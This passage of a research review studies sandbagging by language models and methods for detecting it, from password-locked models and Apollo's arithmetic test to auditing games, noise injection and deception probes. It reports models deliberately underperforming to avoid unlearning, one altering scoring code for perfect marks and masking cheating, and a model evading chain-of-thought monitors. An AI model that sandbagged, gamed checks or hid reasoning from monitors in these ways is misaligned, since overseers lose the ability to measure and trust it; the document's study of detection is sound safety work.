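A model with the same lock is a much less convincing stand-in for one that schemes on its own. The locked model responds to an arbitrary string and has learned from examples when to fail and what failure should look like. A scheming model would have to work out for itself that it was being tested and that a low score would help it, and it could change its approach if the tester did. Fine-tuning may also change a model only slightly, as Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. Nobody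 knows how deeply sandbagging would be embedded if it developed during a model's original training, so methods that unlock a fine-tuned model may not work on such a model.

*Exploration Hacking* (2026) comes somewhat closer to the scheming case. It fine-tuned models to keep underperforming on biosecurity and AI research tasks while a tester tried to bring out the ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The models could resist this elicitation and still perform normally in other areas. But they resisted because they had been trained to, and the paper reports that current frontier models show no natural tendency to resist.

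## Underperformance by models that were not instructed

A password-locked model underperforms because somebody trained it to. It would be more worrying if a model underperformed only because it had learned that a high score would have bad consequences. Researchers have seen this in a few models from 2024 and 2025, always in artificial settings. The 2026 findings on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models contain no clear case, although the methods used could miss careful underperformance.

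### Apollo's arithmetic test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published the best-known experiment in December 2024 as part of a study of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers don't share. The model had to solve multiplication problems and could read documentation about the test. In one version of the documentation, a score above 50% would prevent the model's deployment and trigger training to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. In the comparison version, a low score had the bad consequence. The problems were equally hard in both versions, so a lower score in the first suggests the model was responding to the threat.

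Apollo tested models with and without a stated goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of scheming research, describes the main condition, in which the model's goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research. That goal gave the model an obvious reason to protect its arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus still underperformed when Apollo gave them no goal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, notes that with no other goal in the prompt, 3.5 Sonnet did 16% worse when a high score would lead to unlearning than when a low score would.

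Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) calls the no-goal condition the suite's "only clean measurement of propensities". If a tester gives a model a goal and adds that nothing else matters, the model may scheme only because it takes the prompt seriously. Without a goal in the prompt, any motive has to come from training. The distinction is fair, but the no-goal condition still shows the model a threat, so it doesn't show what the model would do in a test whose documentation never mentions consequences.

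In follow-up experiments, Apollo added questions on physics, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in case the multiplication result was a fluke, and 3.5 Sonnet underperformed in all of them. To test whether the model was trying to please developers who seemed to want a low score, Apollo replaced the threat of unlearning with a statement that a high score would make the developers very sad. The model then did not underperform. It did underperform when a high score would lead to unlearning that made it more helpful to users, so a wish to be helpful doesn't explain the behaviour well either. Apollo thought the model was acting more as if it aimed to be deployed with its capabilities intact.

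The effect depended partly on the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Carlsmith reports that 3.5 Sonnet also did worse on multiplication without a chain of thought, but Apollo could not get consistent underperformance without one across the wider set of subjects. Apollo found a weak effect after making the questions much easier, for instance by replacing three-digit multiplication with one-digit addition. The model may have struggled to work out a difficult answer and a reason to withhold it at the same time.

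Training can change the tendency. Apollo compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released version. When the prompt contained a mild goal or no goal, the released version schemed about half as often across seven tasks, including the sandbagging test. Apollo cautions that its scenarios are simple and says it finds it hard to draw practical recommendations from the rates.

### The dispute over o3

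In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo studied a training method meant to reduce scheming. They found that OpenAI's o3 also sandbagged when a high arithmetic score threatened its deployment. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Why Did My Model Do That?*, they concluded that this behaviour seemed "at least partially driven by avoiding consequences" for deployment or for the model's capabilities, and that neither obedience nor a wish to satisfy an imagined grader fully explained it.

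In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues look for ways to distinguish a scheming model from a confused one. They began with DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in a close variant of the arithmetic test. The usual prompt said that the testers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. This confused R1, which tended to treat the documentation as an instruction. A model that interprets the documentation this way and stays below 50% is doing what it thinks the user wants.

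Singh and Kroiz's team then tried two ways to remove the confusion. In one, they deleted the sentence about deployment, lengthened the documentation and marked the section on consequences as meant for developers. In the other, they moved the consequences into a log of past edits, with a note that the model should not see such thresholds during testing. o3 stopped sandbagging in both cases. This supports the explanation that o3 had sandbagged out of confusion, although the team concedes that the developers-only label could work as an instruction not to sandbag.

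One of the 2025 study's authors replied with results from its wider set of runs, which used 200 samples per condition. The table shows how far o3's accuracy fell under prompts without the confusing sentence.

| What the prompt asked for | Consequence of a high score | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | No deployment, and unlearning | 10.6% |
| Minimal prompt | Developers use a better model instead | 4.1% |
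| A test of capability | No deployment, and unlearning | 9.9% |
| A test of capability | Developers use a better model instead | 6.5% |
| A test of capability, with the best possible score wanted | No deployment | 5.1% |
| A test of capability, with the best possible score wanted | Unlearning | 14.4% |

o3 showed no significant sandbagging under any of the prompts when the stated consequence was trivial or unrelated to the model, such as a spreadsheet update, a loss of points or a change in EU regulation. If o3 had been treating every stated consequence as a hint to score low, it should have underperformed in these cases too. The critic who had asked for this comparison agreed that it answered the objection.

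The six results are examples from a larger set, and the last two are significant only at the 5% level, so some of them may be due to chance. Together with the null results for trivial consequences, they still give decent support to the study's modest claim that avoiding consequences explains part of o3's behaviour in this scenario. The author does not claim that o3 was trying to preserve itself.

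### Claude Mythos Preview

An experiment of this kind gives a model a motive to underperform and checks whether it does, whereas a developer checking a real safety test has to look for signs of underperformance that nobody induced. Anthropic looked for such signs in April 2026 in transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview's dangerous-capability tests. It used all 403 transcripts from the non-biological tests of the final model and a random sample of 597 from the biological tests. The biological transcripts came from a helpful-only version of the model because the ordinary version tends to refuse those questions.

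Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and separately for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher then reviewed all twenty cases that scored above a low cut-off. They all came from tests of AI research ability.

| What the researcher found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview found a way to cheat and declined to use it | 4 |
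| It considered cheating and went ahead | 2 |
| It kept to the original instructions when later messages urged it to do more | 4 |
| It submitted a good answer and only then refused the task | 5 |
| It refused at once | 1 |
| It altered the scoring system to give itself perfect scores | 2 |
| The grader saw only part of a long transcript | 2 |
| Possible sandbagging | 1 |

These add up to 21, so one transcript or segment may fall into two categories. Most of the cases would mislead someone who looked only at the score. In the first category, for example, behaving well lowered the model's score, in some tasks to zero.

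The possible sandbagging case involved hiding cheating. Mythos Preview's task was to train a model on supplied data and submit predictions for a test set. It used administrator access to find the correct answers and the scoring code, then built several unfairly accurate solutions, the best with an error of almost zero. It reasoned that such a result would look suspicious to a human reviewer, and submitted a version with an error of 0.89.

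Anthropic writes that this is "not a central example of deliberate sandbagging", because the stated motive was to avoid suspicion of cheating. The choice probably didn't lower the recorded result, because the task was pass or fail and the model's reasoning put 0.89 well inside the passing range. Anthropic still found the behaviour concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

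The check gives some reassurance about biology, where the grader flagged none of the 597 transcripts. If the true rate of sandbagging is *p* and the grader catches a share *r* of it, the chance of finding nothing is

(1 − *rp*)⁵⁹⁷

A perfect grader would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one case if the rate *p* were 0.5%. For a grader that catches one case in ten, *p* would have to be at least 5% to give the same chance. Anthropic calls the check "lightweight". In biology, the check used the helpful-only version of the model, so it could not detect sandbagging that appears only in the released model.

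### Later Claude, GPT and Gemini models

Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, a later model in the series that includes Claude Fable 5, found no sandbagging or long-horizon strategic deception. The same report describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions in system prompts to assert things it knows to be false. This makes the model's own account of its effort somewhat less trustworthy, although it is a different failing from sandbagging.

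Monitoring a model's chain of thought can miss most of its sandbagging, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI told Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on WMDP, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model checked their chains of thought for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor still caught nearly 100% of Sol's sandbagged answers but less than 11% of Astra's. On a set of software tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

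The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none of the WMDP sandbagging by either model, regardless of the instructions. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra did not disguise its sandbagging on WMDP when OpenAI merely mentioned the monitor, which is reassuring. But these tests don't measure how often Astra would underperform without being asked to.

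Outside testers studied how Astra behaves when it is not told to underperform. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. In a separate simulation, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. Quietly doing bad work is close to sandbagging, so these low rates are some evidence that Astra does not sandbag, but neither test gave the model a reason to avoid a high score.

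Apollo also had only three days to test Astra, with access to its chain of thought for two of them. It does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned, partly because the testing was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

AISI had no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging in models up to October 2025. It drew no conclusion on whether Astra evades monitors, because it did not test this directly. It did measure how hard a mathematics problem Astra can solve without written reasoning, based on how long the problem would take a person. The result was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not consistently sandbag without written reasoning, so its chain of thought was a good place to look for evidence, but Astra may be able to sandbag without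 writing down its plan.

There is less evidence on Google's models, and the findings here predate Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four established risk domains and treats misalignment under a separate, "exploratory" approach. According to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies*, Gemini 3.1 showed more scheming-related reasoning than versions 3.0 and 2.5. The commenter also said that removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the prompt reduced sabotage, which suggests that some of the sabotage was a reaction to wording that made the scenario sound like an experiment.

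### How evaluation awareness affects the results

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. To perform differently in tests than in ordinary use, a model needs some way to tell them apart, and recent models often can. OpenAI's card gives several rates of evaluation awareness based on what models wrote in their chains of thought. The wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*, which quotes Anthropic's system card, gives a rate based on that model's internal activity. This rate also covers suspicions the model did not write down.

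| Model | Setting | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, next level down | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, same level | 27.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | About 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 2.8% |
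| Several models | The real coding work behind the simulation | 0.76% |

The settings differ too much to rank the companies. Models may also recognise a test without writing that they do, so the written rate is only a minimum. As Transformer points out, Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so its true rate of recognising tests may be higher. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

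A model taking a test such as WMDP will almost certainly recognize it as a test, since few real users send hundreds of four-choice questions about weapons. It matters more whether the model connects a high score with a consequence and believes that the consequence is real. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of that belief in Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. The system prompt told the model to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests and to use its full ability on everything else. The experiment shows how a model with a reason to sandbag responds to a threat it may not believe, but because of that instruction it does not show spontaneous sandbagging.

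The team gave Kimi ordinary data-analysis questions and added a note to some of them. According to the note, the question was part of a dangerous-capability test, the model already had ten correct answers, and any more would lead to training that removed the capability. With the note added, Kimi deliberately failed 43% of the questions it had answered correctly without the note. The team then fine-tuned Kimi on invented documents that described the test as real, and the rate rose to 96%. Without the note, Kimi never deliberately failed a question, before or after the fine-tuning.

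The model's reasoning explains most of the change. Before the fine-tuning, Kimi doubted the note in about half of its attempts and sandbagged in only 6% of those. When it accepted the note, it sandbagged in about 95% of attempts. A model that recognizes an artificial threat can therefore look honest in an experiment like Apollo's and still sandbag when it believes a threat is real, so a null result from a highly test-aware model offers little reassurance.

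Haroen and colleagues also searched for natural cases by putting 13 open-weight reasoning models in scenarios with threats such as decommissioning. None reliably behaved well only because it suspected oversight. Some declined the bad action out of honesty, while others took it despite recognising the test. The scenarios did not reward low scores, so the search provides little evidence about sandbagging in particular. The team also warns that its method can miss the tendency in a model that has it.

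Awareness of being evaluated can also make a model behave worse. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions after reasoning that a scenario was contrived. It tended to treat the scenario as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. Artificial experiments may therefore overstate sandbagging in some models and understate it in others, and a reader can't determine which from a higher awareness rate alone.

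### Which explanation fits best

The best evidence of strategic intent is that the behaviour changes with the stated consequence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its scores to avoid unlearning but not to spare the developers' feelings, and o3 ignored consequences involving spreadsheets and EU rules. Neither pattern looks like general carelessness. But strategic intent doesn't require a lasting goal, since a model could pick up the aim of staying deployed from the documentation and drop it when the conversation ends.

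Role-play is harder to rule out than these comparisons suggest. A model that treats the scenario as a story about an AI under threat would also respond to unlearning and ignore a spreadsheet, because only unlearning fits the story. The low score would be equally misleading either way, but the two explanations predict different behavior in other settings. A role-playing model should stop underperforming when the dramatic cues are gone, while a strategic one should continue wherever it believes a high score will have bad consequences for it. The six o3 results with a plainer prompt are slight evidence against role-play, but that prompt still included the threat.

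Refusal cannot explain the arithmetic results, because multiplication is harmless, but it explains low scores in biology much better than sandbagging does. On OpenAI's 60-question test of practical knowledge for making biological threats, Astra scored 63.3%, below the expert threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score was 90%. That means Astra answered 38 questions correctly, refused 16, and got about six wrong. OpenAI's refusals include "safe completions", which are helpful up to a point but leave out part of the answer. A tester who marked these as ordinary wrong answers could mistake a working safeguard for deliberate underperformance.

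Plain error includes misunderstanding as well as bad arithmetic. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve a prompt for solving mathematics problems. The model often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. This looks like deliberate cheating, but poor judgement seems the more likely cause, because the model stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this.

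Random mistakes should be about equally common in two otherwise identical conditions, so they can't explain a gap between the two. Apollo's experiments include this comparison, but a developer who runs a dangerous-capability test once has only one score and nothing to compare it with. Error, weak elicitation and refusal therefore remain more likely explanations for the low scores in system cards than deliberate underperformance. All three are common, and the 2026 reports contain no confirmed case of a model hiding an ability on its own initiative.

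## Tests of methods for detecting sandbagging

The 2026 reports contain no confirmed case of sandbagging, but this is reassuring only to the extent that testers' methods can detect it. Researchers check those methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately made to sandbag, because they know how well these models perform when not holding back.

Detecting that a model is holding back is different from eliciting its full capability. If a short round of fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 80%, the tester has elicited the capability and can decide which safeguards the model needs, but doesn't know why the first score was low. A detector might correctly flag the same model without showing that it can score 80%.

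Detection can also produce false alarms, which mean wrongly accusing a developer or its model of deception. Elicitation does not carry this risk, because raising an honest model's score does no harm. A useful detector therefore has to clear honest models as well as catch sandbaggers.

### The auditing game

In December 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues) reported a blinded trial of detection methods. Most of the researchers worked at AISI, and the others at Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. A red team of three or four people trained five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained the models.

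The five tests covered reasoning, programming, expert-level science, capture-the-flag hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. A model counted as a sandbagger if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. Honest models could score no more than 5 points below the model they were based on. The rules let the red team make honest models look suspicious, so the blue team could not win by flagging everything. The blue team could also compare models with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model it knew to be honest.

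In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it could not train them. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 worked examples from a stronger model. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

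| Model | True status | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly classified one of the five models in phase one (Oak) and two in phase two (Cedar and Maple). It would have got three right by calling every model honest. After phase one, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", the model that sandbagged most widely.

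The team was probably less certain than these figures suggest. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to every honest model, so it had a reason to exaggerate its confidence. It still made errors, most notably about Yew, which was in effect a copy of the reference model that the team knew to be honest. The team had expected the five models to be more capable than the reference, so it read ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as signs of sandbagging.

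Varying the prompt misled the team more than any other method. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Many prompts helped honest models at least as much as sandbaggers, and different honest models responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor basis for comparison. The team's verdict on Oak was correct, but it relied on a gain of only 8 points on the hacking test.

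Prompting the models to confess also failed. *Did you lie?* (2026) later put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models, including Cedar and Oak. Cedar and two other sandbagging models falsely denied that they were password-locked. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the red team had used to build Cedar and Oak, falsely confessed on three questions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six. Three other ordinary models made no false confessions.

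Reading transcripts revealed nothing suspicious about Cedar, which limits what testers can conclude from clean transcripts. *White box control at UK AISI*, for example, describes how Claude Sonnet 4 read 2,700 records from tests of AI agents that AISI ran from January to March 2025. Claude found some refusals and some signs of evaluation awareness, but no sandbagging. AISI says it searched for overt signs, and a model like Cedar would probably have passed.

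### What one worked example revealed

Fine-tuning changed the verdict on Cedar. For each test, the blue team took a transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem that the suspect model struggled with. The team fine-tuned the suspect model repeatedly on that transcript, measured its test score at several points, and kept the best one. It used only one example, hoping to unlock a hidden ability without teaching an honest model much.

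Training on one correct demonstration restored every sandbagger's full performance on the tests where it had underperformed. Taylor and colleagues showed this for Oak only after the game, because the blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking test. The team also hadn't trained Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues think that with this extra training, the team would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew, which would have given it four correct verdicts out of five.

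The same training is a poor detector because it can also raise the scores of honest models. The fifth model, Baobab, was honest, but one demonstration raised its science score by 10 points. The reference model also gained 10 points on some of the reasoning questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

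The size of a gain can also overstate how much a model is sandbagging. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. A tester without the password might have concluded that Oak was hiding almost three times as much as it was. The extra gain may come from ordinary under-elicitation, which training removes along with any sandbagging.

The team also tried training a model on one test and measuring it on another. Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking test after training on a single science example, but Oak gained nothing on that test from examples of other tasks. Training the models to comply with harmful requests did not improve either sandbagger's performance. Testers therefore can't assume that training on examples of one skill will reveal another.

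The results support training every model on the test before measuring its capability, even when no one suspects sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this to developers for the short term. But the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside testers often can't train the models they evaluate. For open-ended work such as research, it may also be impossible to write a perfect demonstration. The institute also wants better detectors, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

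Before the main game, the teams played a 40-hour trial with simpler models. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, was moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The contrast with the main game suggests that a detector that works on a fixed sandbagger may miss one adapted to that detector.

Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often any method works. If the five models in the main game were a random sample, two correct verdicts out of five would be consistent with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Both sandbaggers in that game came from the same base model, and all the tests had clear right answers.

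A model that sandbagged naturally could be easier or harder to catch than these password-locked models. It might reveal its plan in its chain of thought, but it might also resist the training that unlocked Cedar and Oak. The post *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* argues that the password locks could have favoured either team, for instance because fine-tuning may leave unusually strong internal traces that make a model easier to catch.

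### Scores below chance

The simplest detection method uses only a model's answers. It is the symptom-validity test from neuropsychology, which Cacioli used to look for scores too low to come from guessing.

On *n* questions with a chance *p* of guessing each one correctly, the expected score is *np* and the standard deviation is

√(*np*(1 − *p*))

On a test with 100 four-choice questions, random guessing gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A score of 12 is three standard deviations below that average. A guesser would score that low only about once in 1,000 tests, so such a score suggests that the model knew many of the right answers and avoided them.

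A tester who runs many such tests needs a stricter cut-off, because some low scores will occur by luck. Cacioli tested 12 combinations of model and subject and required a probability below about 0.0008 for each. By that standard, 11 correct answers out of 100 would count as evidence, but 12 would narrowly miss the cut-off.

The test rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses most sandbaggers. Suppose a model knows 80 of the 100 answers and guesses at the other 20, which gives it about 5 more. Pure guessing would produce a score of 14 or below less than 1% of the time. To score that low, the model would have to give wrong answers to 71 of the 80 questions it can answer. If it gives wrong answers to only half of them, it can expect to score 45, which looks like a weak but honest result.

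The test can't detect sandbagging by a model that scores at chance, because a model without the knowledge would also get about 25 answers right. Adding questions doesn't solve this. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, any score below about 22% would be suspicious, but 25% would still look like ignorance. Unlearning methods aim for about 25%, so the test can't help show whether they have removed the knowledge.

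According to Cacioli, people who fake memory loss rarely score below chance, so clinicians combine several tests. Checking for below-chance scores also failed to detect sandbagging in Cacioli's three small models, partly because one of them favoured certain answer letters. The same check would easily have detected sandbagging by Claude Opus 5 in the experiment by Gan and colleagues.

A score below chance doesn't establish a motive either. A model may avoid correct answers because it is following an instruction, or because of a quirk in how the software selects its answers.

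### Unusual patterns of answers

A sandbagger that scores above chance may still miss the wrong questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. In the simplest version, a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

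A model with an ability of 2 has a 95% chance of correctly answering an easy question with a difficulty of −1, and a 27% chance with a hard question with a difficulty of 3. It is about 55 times as likely to get only the easy one right as only the hard one. One improbable pair of answers proves nothing, but a "person-fit" score can measure how improbable the whole pattern is over hundreds of questions.

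On HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, this score detected models that sandbagged selectively. It largely missed models that sandbagged uniformly, since a model that does worse on everything has the same pattern of answers as a weaker model. The cut-off allowed false alarms for 10% of genuine models. A second check can reveal a uniform drop by comparing a model's estimated ability with a genuine earlier measurement, but someone testing a model for the first time has no such measurement.

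The same work describes a partial safeguard against a developer submitting one model for testing and releasing another. The method compares a model's answers to 500 selected questions with stored answers, and it correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A regulator could use this method to check that the public model is the one it tested.

Asking each question in several ways provides another kind of pattern. *Same Question, Different Lies* calls this cross-context consistency, or C³. A tester rewrites a question without changing its meaning, collects the model's answers to all the versions, and uses a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two such lists, *u* and *v*, the distance between the answers is

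1 − (*u* · *v*)/(|*u*||*v*|)

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction, and it grows as the answers differ more in meaning. The tester averages the distances, and a high average suggests sandbagging. The method needs no examples of sandbagging and no access to the model's internal activity.

C³ is based on the idea that a model pretending not to know something has to decide how to answer each time, so its answers may be less consistent than those of a model that really doesn't know. *Same Question, Different Lies* compares the sandbagger to an employee who underperforms to avoid extra work. A colleague who really struggles makes the same mistakes every time, but the pretender has to choose where to hold back and may choose differently when the task returns in a different form. This is plausible, although an honest model that finds two answers about equally likely may also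 switch between them when the wording changes.

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports that C³ caught 67% of sandbagging and wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases. If these rates held for whole models, and 50 out of 1,000 models were sandbagging, C³ would catch about 33 of them but also flag about 48 of the 950 honest models. Fewer than half of the flagged models would actually be sandbagging. That may be good enough for choosing which models to examine more closely, but not for deciding that a developer has cheated.

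Lin and colleagues also tested lie detectors that learn to classify a model's text as honest or deceptive. These caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. The detectors had learned to tell the models apart, and could do so even when both were honest. The team found a related fault in AI models used as monitors, which tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious. This makes a monitor least reliable on a dangerous-capability test, where an honest model that lacks the knowledge gives many wrong answers.

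A tester can also vary a question's apparent setting. *Playing dumb* compares a model's accuracy on formal and casual versions of the same biosecurity questions. A large gap suggests that the model behaves differently when tested, and the tester can measure it without knowing the model's true ability. So far, the evidence comes from models instructed to sandbag. A model could also recognise the casual version as a test, and then there might be no gap.

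### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues test for sandbagging by randomly damaging a model's weights. This should make the model perform worse, so if it performs better, something may have been suppressing its performance. The tester needs permission to change the weights but doesn't need to know their values.

The tester first measures the model's normal accuracy, *b*. The tester then adds a small random number to each weight and runs the test again, raising the noise level in 100 small steps up to 0.01, beyond which the models stopped making sense. After five such sweeps with different random numbers, the tester takes the highest accuracy, *m*, and calculates the improvement ratio

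*φ* = *m*/*b*

An honest model should have a ratio close to 1. A sandbagging model's ratio may be much higher if the noise disrupts whatever makes it underperform before it disrupts the underlying ability. The table gives some published ratios for WMDP and the school mathematics test GSM8K.

| Model and test | Cause of the low score | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
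| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Prompt | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, WMDP | Prompt | 1.05 | 2.04 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, part of GSM8K | Threat in the documentation | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The Mistral Large result is the most interesting because the prompt encouraged the model to do its best. The model had also read a developer's note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment, and it solved only about 20 of 30 problems. Two copies altered with noise solved all 30, and neither mentioned the note in its reasoning. The test was small and artificial, but the noise both exposed the underperformance and showed what the model could do.

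Honest models also tend to have a ratio slightly above 1, since the best of about 500 runs often beats the normal score by luck. The ranges for honest and sandbagging models nearly overlap. Honest Llama-3-8B had a ratio of 1.14 on GSM8K, while the sandbagging version had 1.18 on WMDP. A classifier that used only the ratio still identified 96.2% of cases correctly when Tice and colleagues tested it on models it had not seen.

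The method did much worse on the models from the auditing game. When Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was not. They had typically seen ratios of about 2 for models prompted to sandbag. The difference between 1.09 and 1.04 was statistically significant, but the results varied too much to classify individual cases, and Cedar often improved with noise even when its password was present. Noise may reveal ordinary under-elicitation as well as sandbagging, although they could not confirm this.

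The amount of computation required is another obstacle. About 500 runs of WMDP's biology questions would require more than 600,000 answers, which is feasible for multiple-choice questions, but an agent may need hours for a single hacking task. Tice and colleagues also warn that noise might destroy a model's ability to do difficult work as quickly as it disrupts sandbagging.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The blue team's probes followed a method from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. The researcher tells a model to pretend to be either honest or dishonest, shows it true or false statements and records the activations. If *x* is the list of activations at one point in the text, the probe computes

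score = 1/(1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

and training finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that best separate the honest cases from the dishonest ones. The researcher then averages the scores over a whole answer, or takes the highest, and compares the result with a cut-off based on ordinary conversations.

Detectors are often scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 50%. In AISI's early work, probes scored 97% to 99% on a hacking test where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was prompted to do badly. A second AI model that read only the transcripts scored 74%. With a cut-off that allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the best probe caught 88% of the sandbagging and wrongly flagged 2% of honest attempts.

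That experiment contained only 17 sandbagging transcripts, so 88% is 15 transcripts. A commenter on *White box control at UK AISI* also objected that a probe might detect the instruction to sandbag in the prompt without detecting any decision by the model to hold back. A real evaluation would contain no such instruction, so the probes may do worse there.

The objection has some support. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for three behaviours, including sandbagging. Removing prompts and reasoning that mentioned the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. A fall of 38 points would take a probe from 97% to 59%, not far above guessing. AISI's probes also got worse on models it had fine-tuned to sandbag.

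Probes can also fail when the kind of deception changes. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reproduced the AUROC figures of 0.96 to 0.999 reported for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then applied the method to five smaller models. The probes averaged 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 on other datasets, which is slightly worse than guessing. Larger models may give better results.

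A tester also has to choose which probe to trust. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers of a model, and selected the best by its performance on labelled examples. Someone testing an unfamiliar model for sandbagging has no labelled examples from that model, and a probe that worked on another model may not work on this one.

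The auditing game shows how hard this choice is in practice. Cedar's deception scores from the probes were high on many tests, and more consistently high than any other model's. This was better evidence than the blue team realised, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Its caution was understandable, since the probes were also triggered by harmless habits in other models and couldn't detect when Oak was sandbagging. One false alarm, on Maple, disappeared after the game when the team took the baseline from a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations.

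Probes trained on sandbagging did no better than the general deception probes. Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features that people can try to interpret. In Cedar and Oak, they found active features related to errors, hedging and refusal. But the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model during the tests was also related to refusing an unethical request, so a blinded tester could easily have accused it of sandbagging too.

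Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judge the performance of their own probes "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". But probes take little compute to run once trained, and they gave the blue team its best evidence before the team could train the models. Their results make more sense as a reason to investigate a model further than as proof that it sandbagged.

### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

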